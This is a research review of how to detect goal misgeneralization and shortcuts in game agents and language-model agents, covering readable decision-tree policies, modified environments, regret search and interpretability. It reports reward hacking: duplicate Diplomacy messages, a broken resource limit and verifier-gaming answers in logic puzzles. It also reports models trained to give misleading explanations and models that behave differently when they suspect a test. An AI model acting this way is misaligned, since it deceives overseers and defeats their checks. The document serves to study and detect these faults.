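Almost every readable policy described so far tests quantities that already had names, such as the height of a paddle or the load on a power line. An agent that works from images receives pixels, and a language-model agent receives text, so someone has to name the relevant quantities before anyone can read a rule. In research on video games, a program usually reads the objects' names and positions from the game's memory. Some methods learn them from pixels, but they leave part of the agent unreadable. For language-model agents, a readable policy seems feasible for a single narrow decision but not for the whole agent.

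### Object lists from the console's memory

The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of memory, and an emulator can expose all of them. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, worked out where each game stores its objects in those bytes. People, random programs and trained agents played the games while a simple vision program tracked the objects by colour, and the researchers looked for bytes that changed along with an object's position. They also altered bytes one at a time and watched what moved on the screen. The resulting tool reads a list of objects from memory for 44 games, about 50 times faster than the vision program. SCoBots and INTERPRETER both get their object lists from it.

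Networks that had to find the objects in the images did worse. The researchers compared their tool, OCAtari, with SPACE and SPOC, two methods that learn to detect objects without labelled examples. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the objects and reports few that aren't there. Over seven games, OCAtari averaged 94%, SPOC 77% and SPACE 31%. In Tennis, SPOC scored 40% and SPACE 4%. Many Atari objects are just a few pixels across, which makes them unusually hard to detect, and newer detectors may do better. But a program can't look up the objects around a robot in memory, as it can in a game.

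### Worse lists

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a weaker detector in their work on SCoBots. They trained agents on object lists, leaving out each object with a 5% chance and shifting every position by a random error with a standard deviation of three pixels. The agents scored about as well as before on eight of nine games and noticeably worse on Kangaroo.

This is encouraging, but the agents in the test chose their actions with a small neural network, not a decision tree. A tree may be more sensitive to noise because its action can flip when a measurement crosses a threshold. For example, the Skiing agent's tree steers right when the horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels. Both measured positions contain errors, so the error in the distance has a standard deviation of about 4.2 pixels (3 × √2). If the true distance is 19 pixels, the measured distance falls below the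 threshold about one time in six. A single wrong move may not matter in Skiing, since the agent can correct it in the next frame.

The simulated errors were also random, whereas a real detector tends to fail in the same circumstances, such as when two objects overlap. An agent could learn to use such a failure as a cue. Delfosse and colleagues note that in earlier work, agents did worse when a learned detector replaced OCAtari after training.

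*CDE* (2025) trains robots from camera images and uses a vision-language model (a model that handles both images and text) to outline the relevant objects. The outlines were imperfect, and feeding them directly to the policy made learning unstable. The camera on the robot's wrist also often didn't show the target object. The method therefore uses the outlines only during training, to encourage the network to represent the objects internally. That may help the robot learn, but it doesn't give an auditor a list of named inputs for a tree.

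### Lists with gaps

OCAtari counts something as an object if it is small and the agent can interact with it, and leaves out the background. This is harmless in Pong because the walls never move and the agent can learn where they are. In Ms. Pac-Man the background includes the maze, and Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent needs the walls to find its way. An agent could still memorize a fixed maze, but its tree would then contain tests such as "if the horizontal position is between 40 and 52, go up". Without a map of the maze, a reader could not tell such a test from a shortcut. The missing oxygen gauge in Seaquest is a simpler gap of the same kind.

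A shortcut outside the chosen vocabulary cannot appear in the rules. Listing every feature that might matter would reduce this risk, but the computation grows quickly. Because INTERPRETER adds the differences between pairs of features, fitting a tree with p features takes about p + 1 times as much computation as it would without them, or 55 times as much for the 54 features it keeps in Seaquest. Removing the features that never change kept the Atari games within memory limits, but Kohler and colleagues warn that this may not be enough in other environments.

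Removing constant features is also risky for an audit, though not for performance. In a level like DistShift, the goal stays in the same corner throughout training. If its coordinates were on the list of input features, INTERPRETER would delete them because they never change. The resulting program couldn't include the goal, so the auditor wouldn't know whether the network had learned to recognise it or had memorised the route. An auditor who uses this step should keep the list of deleted features and ask what would happen if each one changed.

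### Tasks that need too many rules

Even with a complete list, a tree that people can read may be too small for the task. With 64 nodes, INTERPRETER's programs matched or beat the neural networks on six of eight Atari games and matched them on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Swimmer. No program of up to 64 nodes matched the network on Tennis or on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot. The result depends partly on the method, since Ringer and Tokic's much larger trees did poorly on HalfCheetah. So a failure with one kind of tree doesn't prove that no readable policy exists.

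Kohler and colleagues found a partial way around the problem in Tennis, where the player sometimes plays on the upper side of the net and sometimes on the lower side, and needs a different strategy for each. They extracted a 32-node program for each side, plus a one-line rule that picks between them. Together these did better than a single 64-node program, but the method depended on a person noticing that the game could be split this way.

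*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) introduces NEXUS, a method based on this kind of division because rules for individual joystick moves become too complex to read. A NEXUS agent has several skills, such as "shoot enemies" or "move up", each a neural network with its own reward. A higher-level policy decides which skill to use. A language model proposes the skills and writes their rewards and the rules for choosing between them, using sources such as the game's manual. In one version, exactly one rule applies in any state and determines the skill. In another, the rules only exclude unsuitable skills, and a trained network picks from the rest.

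Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS on Seaquest, Kangaroo and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Ordinary agents again mostly fought enemies in Seaquest and Kangaroo, while NEXUS agents learned a wider range of skills, including climbing and collecting fruit.

NEXUS agents are easier to understand, but this gives an auditor only limited help in finding a wrong goal. In the version with one rule per state, a language model wrote the rules and training never changed them, so they can't reveal a goal that the agent picked up in training. Anything the agent learned is inside the skills, which nobody can read. In the other version, the learned choice between skills is also inside a network. The auditor does get a record of which skill was active when something went wrong. The experiments don't test the method on pixels, because the agents received ready-made object lists.

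### Learning the concepts

Some recent methods learn part of the vocabulary instead of having people define all of it. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) learns what a phrase like "left of" should mean in each game, because the useful meaning varies. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Skiing, what counts is the player's position relative to the midpoint between two flags. GRAIL represents each relation as a small neural network that takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Training adjusts these networks to increase the reward, with a penalty for differing from a generic version of each relation written by a language model. The penalty is necessary because reward alone would not keep the meanings of "left" and "right" from being swapped.

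Because each relation takes only two numbers as input, Shindo and colleagues could draw it as a heatmap around an object. In Kangaroo, "left" covered horizontal bands along the platforms, and in Skiing it covered a diagonal region above each flag. An auditor of such an agent would have to check these maps as well as the rules, because a rule like "go right if the player is left of the ladder" can look sensible even when "left of" has come to mean something else.

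In the full games, GRAIL also mixes in a second policy, a neural network that sees the raw pixels. If β is the weight of that network, the agent's action probabilities are

π = β · π(network) + (1 − β) · π(rules).

Suppose the rules give "right" a probability of 1, the network gives "left" a probability of 0.9, and β is 0.7. The agent then goes left 63% of the time, although every readable action rule points right. Separate readable rules set β, for example giving control to the network when a monkey is close, so an auditor can at least see where the action rules stop mattering. Skiing is the only game in which the rules always have control. GRAIL still takes its objects from OCAtari.

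Other methods find concepts without naming them. *Prism* (2026) trains an agent to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, sorts the network's internal representations of board positions into a fixed number of clusters, and trains a new policy that receives only the cluster number. The new policy is in effect a table with one row per cluster, which a person could easily read. But "in cluster 17, play here" means little until someone looks at the positions in that cluster and works out what they have in common. If the network grouped them by an irrelevant cue, the table would not show it.

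In *Escaping Local Views* (2026), agents that fight as a team learn a set of concept slots without labels. The researchers then name each slot after the part of the agents' observations that contributes most to it, such as a particular enemy or the agent's own condition. They force one slot at a time on or off and watch the team play ten games. Some slots affected the results much more than others, which is evidence that the agents use them. It is weaker evidence that the names are right, because a slot may also respond to other parts of the observations.

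### Why text is harder

Copying an agent into a decision tree requires named features and a small set of actions. A language-model agent's input might be an email or a web page, and neither has an agreed list of features. Its actions are also text, and two replies can mean the same thing without sharing a word. Fidelity is therefore undefined, because it is unclear when a surrogate has chosen the same action as the agent.

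The right action can also depend on something that happened much earlier. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives the example of a user who withdraws permission to use an external service and later restores it only for public data. Whether the agent may now send a file depends on both messages and on what the file contains. A tree for this agent would need a column for "currently permitted data", which someone would have to think of and a program would have to keep up to date.

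Researchers have therefore tried narrower versions of the problem, either fixing the list of inputs in advance or giving up on rules and looking only for recognisable features.

### Recovering a known tree

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to answer yes or no according to randomly generated decision trees, so they already knew each model's correct readable policy. The trees were one to four tests deep, and each input described a situation with ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, given fields such as the level of oversight and whether logging was on. Some models also learned to explain their answers truthfully, others learned to give a convincing explanation based on the wrong fields, and the rest learned no explanations.

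GPT-5.1 then tried to work out each small model's rule from ten examples of its answers. In some runs, it also received an interpretability tool's output for those examples. GPT-4.1 used the proposed rule to predict the small model's answers to 90 other inputs. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Extra information for GPT-5.1 | No explanations | Truthful explanations | Misleading explanations |
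|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is one of several gradient-based methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input influences the answer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Circuit tracing maps how these features influence one another. Only the gradient-based methods reliably helped, by about three to five points. Zhong and colleagues found that these methods' scores depended mainly on whether a field was part of the rule. The sparse autoencoder's scores distinguished fields in the rule from other fields no better than chance.

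At depth 4, every method scored between 57% and 61%. Much of this poor performance probably comes from the shortage of examples rather than an inability to read a small tree. A complete tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten examples leave at least six of them unseen. A program built to search for decision trees that matched the examples did no better, at 58.2%. Relevance patching was much better at finding which fields the rule used than at recovering the thresholds, and the fields matter more for an audit.

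A real auditor could ask the model thousands of questions. With ten named fields and a yes-or-no answer, ordinary copying into a tree would probably work well, since all the models followed their planted trees on at least 95% of validation inputs. So *Pando* shows how much the list of fields contributes, not that trees can't describe language models. The researchers provided that list, but an auditor of a general-purpose agent would have to invent it. Their models were also small, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the relevant features may be only implicit in the text.

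### Rules for one business process

In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced readable rules for a job at a large logistics company, where auditors decide whether to approve appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. The researchers recorded two experts handling 555 cases, and a language model turned the records into written rules. Over eight rounds, they grouped the rules' errors by cause, corrected the rules, and kept only the corrections that didn't break cases the rules had already got right. This produced 62 rules in five text files. A person then turned them into a Python program and extended it daily while it was in use. The program has 1,193 lines and decides cases without calling a language model.

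On 993 benchmark cases the program was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it received the rules as instructions. The program did only five points better than approving every case, which would have been right 74.6% of the time. On 1,462 held-out cases the program scored 77.3%, and approving everything would have scored 76.6%. Unlike approving everything, the program catches some of the cases that should be rejected. On a separate set of 139 cases it scored 74.1%, while Opus with no rules scored 82.7%.

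The rules describe what human experts do, so *Trace2Policy* is not an audit of a trained agent. It is still useful evidence of how large a readable policy for one text-based decision might be, and of how easily an outsider could misjudge it. Under one rule, the prefix "C:" in a reviewer's comment is a sign of approval. An auditor who didn't know the company would almost certainly flag this as a shortcut, but reviewers use the prefix when they reassign liability, although no documentation mentions it. Refining the rules by hand took about 70 hours of expert time.

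### Features without rules

Sparse autoencoders can help describe an agent's behaviour without anyone choosing the features in advance. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large language model, Qwen3, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray each other. A transcript of one game is about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers passed the transcripts through a different model with a sparse autoencoder of about 262,000 features and looked for features that became more or less common during training. A language model then described these features and grouped similar ones.

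Yan and colleagues tested the descriptions by asking other language models which of two short passages came from later in training. For 26 of 29 groups of features (90%), the description significantly improved the answers. The 32 human participants benefited less consistently. A description about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28. A description of the same behaviour had raised the language models' accuracy by 34 points. One cause Yan and colleagues suggest is that some of the passages the participants saw contained no foreign language. They conclude that even features that seem interesting can be "worse than useless to humans". This matches the earlier studies in which people rated explanations highly without making better decisions.

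The features did lead to one discovery useful to an auditor. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases, and a feature showed that the agent had begun to send duplicates. The researchers investigated and found that it was also writing duplicate diary entries. Sending duplicate messages exploits a flaw in the reward, but duplicating diary entries is closer to goal misgeneralization, because the habit had spread to a similar action that earned nothing.

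These features record what the agent wrote, as interpreted by another model. They don't connect situations to actions, so they aren't a readable policy. An auditor can learn from them that duplicates are becoming more common, but not when the agent will send one.

### The fault in language-model agents

Language-model agents learn shortcuts like those that trees exposed in games. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The agent could use a web search and a Python interpreter, and they rewarded it for a correct final answer. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to one kind of question. One cue, added to all the factual questions, was a tag that looked like a reference to a web index.

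They then tested the agent on maths problems with and without the tag. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the agent searched the web in 40.1% of cases with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy hardly differed (83.0% and 84.4%), because it could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. An evaluation that scored only final answers would have missed the shortcut. Another cue, an answer-format instruction, did lower accuracy, from 93.4% to 81.6%.

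The agent learned the shortcut only where it had become competent. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed flat on maths, and cues attached to maths problems had no comparable effect on how often it used Python. The cue also had to suit the tool, since cues that suggested programming raised searches by at most 3.5 percentage points when attached to factual questions.

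Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format cue appeared with questions that needed a search. The table shows the percentage-point increase in unnecessary searches when the cue was present.

| Share of cued training examples that needed a search | Harder maths problems | School maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
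| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect largely vanished below 80%, but this result comes from one cue with a single training run at each level, so it doesn't establish 80% as a general threshold. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped a lot, while here the shortcut survived when 20% of the cued examples contradicted it. In Shen's experiments, breaking a stated limit on resource use could earn more reward than respecting it in only a quarter of the training tasks. After training, the agent broke the limit in 97.9% of attempts on one task. That is a fault in the reward, not a misgeneralized goal, but it is another case in which a minority of examples was enough to change what the agent learned.

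The tool-use fault isn't a perfect example of goal misgeneralization either. The agent still tries to answer the question, and the reward never penalised an unnecessary search. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary, the shortcut disappeared. But as in the games, a cue that correlated with success in training came to control a decision.

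### A rule for choosing tools

A readable policy could cover the choice of tool. There are only three actions (search, run Python or use neither), and an auditor could describe each question by a few features, such as its subject, length and any tags. Changing the cues is also much easier than in Atari, because adding a tag to a maths problem takes one line of code. In training, the tag appeared on all the factual questions and none of the maths problems, so the auditor would have to add tagged maths problems to separate the tag from the subject, as with the two cues in Pong.

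The tree's leaves would need to give the frequency of each action, however. Suppose an auditor records the agent's choices on 500 school maths problems with the tag and 500 without it. At the rates that Yang and colleagues measured, the agent would search on about 200 of the first group and about 5 of the second. An ordinary tree gives each leaf the agent's most common action, which in both groups is not to search. After the usual merging of branches with the same action, the tree would have one rule, "never search on maths problems". Its fidelity would be about 80%, but it would not show the shortcut. A tree that gave frequencies would show the agent searching on 40% of problems with the tag and 1% without it.

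Such a tree would cover only the choice of tool. The language model would still determine what the agent searches for, whether it relies on the results and what it answers. Auditors would have to examine these in other ways, mainly by testing the agent's behaviour.

A developer could also release the rule itself, as Kohler and colleagues did in Tennis, and let it choose the tool while the language model does the rest. But to apply a rule such as "search if the question is factual", the system must first decide whether a question is factual, and for open-ended text it will usually need another neural network to do that. If that network has learned to treat tagged questions as factual, the rule will look sound, but the agent will still search the web for answers to tagged maths problems.

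## How do other ways of detecting a misgeneralized goal compare?

Reading a policy leaves most of a language-model agent unexamined, and even with a small game agent the auditor usually has to confirm a suspicion by another method. Those other methods don't require a readable policy. Developers can change the environment, offer the agent choices that never came up in training, search for situations where it does badly, or study the activity inside its network. The methods differ mainly in how much the tester has to suspect in advance.

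### Changing the environment

The modified environments LazyEnemy and NoDanger belong to HackAtari, a tool that alters Atari games through the console's memory. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool with 50 variations of 16 games, and by the 2025 study by Blüml and colleagues it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. An altered game runs about as fast as the original, so each test is quick to run once someone has worked out which byte controls what.

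A lower score in a changed game doesn't prove much if the change made the game harder, so Blüml and colleagues concentrated on simplifications. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped the cars. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice, they held the ice still. To check that the changed games were easier, they recruited more than 120 people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation for 15. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, dipped slightly in one, and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned a safe route that the new maze blocked.

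The neural networks mostly did much worse in the same variations. Even IMPALA, the best of them, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, although its average over a wider set of variations stayed above the human reference level. SCoBots, the agents with named concepts, had the smallest overall drop, losing 20% of their score relative to human experts. Changes of colour hardly affected them, because they work from lists of objects, but changes in how a game plays often did. So a readable policy can still contain a shortcut, but someone may notice it by reading the policy.

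A drop in score in an easier game could still mean either that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or that it never learned the skill the easier game requires. In the 2024 paper, Delfosse and colleagues also trained new agents directly on the variations, which is a useful control. The table gives average scores for agents trained with PPO and for small groups of people.

| Variation | Agent in the ordinary game | Same agent in the variation | New agent trained on the variation | People, ordinary game | People, variation |
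|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after its return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

In Pong, a new agent learned the variation easily, so the first agent's collapse came from what it had learned in the ordinary game. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents trained on the safe version scored nothing in 10 million frames, probably because the way to the top is too long to find by trial and error. The low NoDanger scores of other Kangaroo agents are therefore weaker evidence of a wrong goal. People did worse in one-armed Boxing than in the ordinary game, so it isn't a simplification.

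Someone also had to think of each variation. A large library reduces this problem, because a tester can run all the variations without suspecting a particular flaw. One HackAtari variation shifts the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels, which players often don't notice. But the library only covers changes that its developers thought of and could make by editing memory. Blüml and colleagues also warn that agent developers may start to tune agents to these particular variations, and that the variations have no common scale of difficulty.

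### Is changing the environment the only way?

Blüml and colleagues make the stronger claim that altering the environment is the only way to show explicitly that a black-box agent relies on a shortcut. Their example is Pong, where importance maps had made the agents look sound. The team knows the problem well, since Kristian Kersting worked on both this study and the original Pong discovery, but it also built the tool for altering environments.

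The claim is too strong if the cues sometimes lead to different actions in ordinary play. In the invented Pong example, a ball-follower and a paddle-follower chose different actions in about 1% of ordinary states. A recording of 100,000 states would contain about 1,000 where they differ, and a tester who suspected that the agent was following the paddle could examine those without modifying the game. This wouldn't work in CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every training level.

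A better version of the claim is that someone has to look at cases where the shortcut and the intended feature disagree. Changing the environment is often the easiest way to get such cases, but not the only one.

### Offering the agent choices

Researchers use most modified environments to test one suspicion at a time. Brown and Young instead measured each of their maze agents' preferences across 276 pairs of objects, recording which object in a pair the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on. Testing one agent took 27,600 runs of up to 200 steps each, or at most about 5.5 million steps, compared with 3 million steps in one stage of training.

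Brown and Young summarised the results with a score for each object, similar to a chess rating. If σ is the logistic function, then

probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, so a tester could try only some pairs and estimate the rest. An object that scores higher than the intended one is a clear warning sign, and testers don't have to suspect that object beforehand.

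The tester has to list the features that might matter, in this case colour and shape. A habit of running to the right, like the CoinRun agent's, would not appear as a preference for any object.

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history, without testing it. In their model, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed ceiling, and its features share the increase according to their salience, meaning how readily the network learns to pursue them.

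Suppose, as an invented example, that the ceiling is 5 and shapes are four times as salient as colours. An agent that trains on red crosses will value "cross" at 4 and "red" at 1. If it then trains on red rings, a red ring starts at 1 and can gain only 4 more, with 3.2 going to "ring" and 0.8 to "red". "Cross" stays at 4 because nothing in the second stage lowers it. If the agent then goes to either a black cross or a black ring, it will choose the cross about 69% of the time (σ(4 − 3.2) = 0.69), even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching rings.

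In the real agents, too, first-stage preferences persisted, and a feature that appeared in both stages grew stronger and held back the learning of new ones. The full model also lets training on one feature change the value of another. It has only 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents, and it predicted their preferences better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried. It also worked for two-stage agents when fitted only to single-stage ones. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the model probably only partly captures the effect of order.

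An auditor could use a prediction like this to decide where to look, but can't use it to rule out a misgeneralized goal in a particular agent. Two agents with the same history and different random seeds would get the same prediction. Seeds can matter a great deal, as in the group of 512 agents where exactly one had a strong preference for the wrong object. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed and used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze.

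### Searching for the levels that reveal the fault

A computer can also look for revealing situations itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this with regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the agent gets there. For a policy π in a level θ,

regret(π, θ) = best possible return in θ − return of π in θ.

An agent that should find cheese in a maze might instead always run to the corner where the cheese usually is. Its regret would be zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels would therefore find the levels that expose the wrong goal, without any information about corners.

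Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this search for training. A program called the adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, the agent trains on them, and the adversary then searches for new ones. In the ideal case, this produces the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible (minimax regret). The researchers proved that a policy within a margin ε of that ideal also comes within ε of the best possible return after release, on any mix of the possible levels. Ordinary training gives no such guarantee when revealing levels are rare.

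In practice the adversary is imperfect. The simpler of the two methods the researchers tested stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the cheese game, where ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. The best combination used the edits and a program that calculated each level's exact best return. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tried, down to one level in 100,000.

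For most real tasks, no program can calculate the best possible return, so developers have to estimate it. They usually use the highest return the agent has had in that level. If the best possible return is 1.0, the agent gets 0.2 and its highest return so far is 0.25, the estimated regret is only 0.05, while the true regret is 0.8. The adversary would then pass over a level it should choose. Something like this happened in the game with keys and chests, where high returns on the revealing levels were hard to reach by luck. The method with edits did worse than ordinary training in that game when it relied on estimates.

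The experiments prevented wrong goals but didn't detect them. A developer who trains this way gets a better agent but doesn't learn whether the previous one was faulty. The same search could probably serve as a test, though, if a developer ran it on a finished agent without further training and looked at the levels with the highest regret. Like reading a policy, this wouldn't require anyone to identify the shortcut first. But it would also turn up levels where the agent is incompetent, and someone would have to separate those from the levels where it pursues the wrong goal.

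For the search to work, the reward must also be correct in unusual levels as well as usual ones, and the level generator must be able to produce a level that reveals the fault. When the training levels always had the cheese in the corner, regret-based training could prevent the fault only if the random edits could move the cheese.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also study the network directly. The best-known example involves an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes finds it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried to find out why.

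They began with its behaviour in about 5,200 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple formula using three distances predicted the outcome in 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for how many steps away it was, which suggests that the agent goes for cheese that looks close. So the agent has at least two goals and switches between them depending on the maze. A reader who expects a policy to have one goal, right or wrong, could misjudge it.

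Mini and colleagues then looked at the activity about halfway through the network, which consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. They inspected the channels by eye and found 11 whose high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity of those channels with activity recorded in another maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

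They could also often steer the agent towards a part of the maze by raising the corresponding number in one channel, one of 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. But they could not steer it everywhere, and moving the cheese always worked better than editing the channels. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network contains other cheese-seeking parts that they had not found.

These experiments are a partial exception to the claim that only changing the environment can show what a black-box agent relies on, because the researchers changed the network's activity while keeping the maze image the same. But they identified the channels by moving the cheese, and they already knew about the fault because Langosco and colleagues had designed the training to produce it.

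Explaining why the agent goes to the corner is harder. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces the fault partly to channels near the end of the same network that push the agent in one direction. In mazes like the training ones, high activity in channel 121 meant that the way to the cheese almost certainly led up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of cases when this channel was highly active, but it usually missed the cheese. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel contributes to the fault, but not why it becomes active on the way to the corner, and information in the network is spread over many other channels.

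Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents from the same family using maps that highlight the parts of the image that most influence a decision. In one maze the map strongly highlighted the cheese, yet the agent moved away from it, towards the top right. An importance map can therefore mislead here in the same way as in Pong. Trim and Grayston also tested whether the agent's habit of moving up came from a preference for that direction or for the top right corner. In a maze where moving left brought the agent closer to the corner, it chose left with a probability of 96%. This supports a preference for the corner, but they did not establish what caused it.

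Some networks have parts with clear roles, but others may not. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has channels that show which direction it will push a box from each square. In *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an agent with several goals had no specialised channel for each goal, and sparse autoencoders didn't find any either. In the *Pando* experiments on language models, only gradient-based tools reliably helped to recover a known rule, and they helped only a little.

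The main difficulty for a release check is that all the work on the maze agent started from a known fault. It took several projects to produce a partial explanation of one agent with 3.5 million parameters. Nobody has yet shown that this approach can find the wrong goal of an unfamiliar agent.

### Rewriting the problem

Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial language model's internals, so they need tests that use only its answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) developed one for logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes some trains, including their cars and whether they go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A program then checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train.

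A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the trains that go east (train 0, train 3 and so on), because the checker evaluates only the results. Helff and colleagues therefore test each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which the trains and cars have new names but the same properties. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of names fails. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing and count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

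The test used 1,000 puzzles, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty. The table gives results on the hardest level for OpenAI models that have since been replaced. The last column counts both shortcuts and genuine solutions, as an ordinary checker would.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 of 250 | 68% |
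| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 of 250 | 77% |

The ordinary checker would have ranked these three models in reverse order. Models that apparently had no training with automatically checked answers, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some shortcuts could fool a reader because the model had written the list of names in the form of a rule, but the renaming test catches these immediately.

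To test whether the checker caused the behaviour, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. One got its reward from the ordinary checker and the other from the checker with new names. After about 250 of the 500 training steps, the first model's reward began to rise above what its answers earned under the stricter check, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second model showed almost no gap.

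This is a fault in the reward, since the checker accepted answers it should have rejected, so it isn't goal misgeneralization. But the test would also work for a wrong goal. The tester changes something that shouldn't matter and sees whether the outcome changes. The experiments on unnecessary web searches used the same kind of test when they added an irrelevant tag to a maths problem. This method requires the tester to know which changes shouldn't matter, and it only catches shortcuts that the change disrupts. A model that relied on the order of the trains, for example, would pass the renaming test. Helff and colleagues used a single type of puzzle, so it isn't clear how common such shortcuts are in other tasks.

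The renaming test is also a clearer exception to the claim about changed environments, because the model only ever sees the original puzzle. The test works because the model's answer is a rule that anyone can apply to another case. A readable policy has the same advantage, since an auditor can work out what a Pong tree would do against a motionless opponent by following its tests on paper.

### When the agent suspects a test

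Tests of behaviour assume that an agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. This is reasonable for an Atari agent but doubtful for advanced language models, which may behave better than they would in real use if they suspect a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

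A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave normally, but its normal behaviour is then much weaker evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 95% of cases. Only about 50 of 1,000 test runs would then be without suspicion. If a fault appeared on average in one of every 100 runs without suspicion, the chance of seeing it at least once in those 50 would be about 40%.

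A surrogate fitted to these runs would have the same problem. Suppose the same model makes unnecessary web searches in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and in 1% when it does. About 30 of the 1,000 runs would contain such a search (10 of the 950 with the suspicion and 20 of the 50 without it). A tree fitted to the runs would show that the agent rarely searches unnecessarily, and its fidelity on those runs would still be excellent. The tree could reveal the difference only if one of its inputs recorded whether the agent suspected a test.

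Modified environments might make an agent more likely to behave differently in tests than in real use, since an odd change can make a task look artificial. Recording the agent in real use would help, but there is little real use before release. A decision tree that chooses the actions itself doesn't have this problem, because its rules are the same in tests and in use, and an auditor can read all of them. But nobody knows how to build such a tree for a whole language-model agent.

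### The methods side by side

Broad testing has exposed many more failures than reading policies has. HackAtari's variations lowered agents' scores in most of the games, while reading a policy uncovered a wrong goal in two. But a lower score often doesn't reveal the cause, and in Pong researchers learned what to change by reading the tree. Few studies report how many hours these methods take, so the table's estimates of effort are rough judgements.

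| Method | Access to the agent | What the tester must know beforehand | Can it find an unsuspected shortcut? | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
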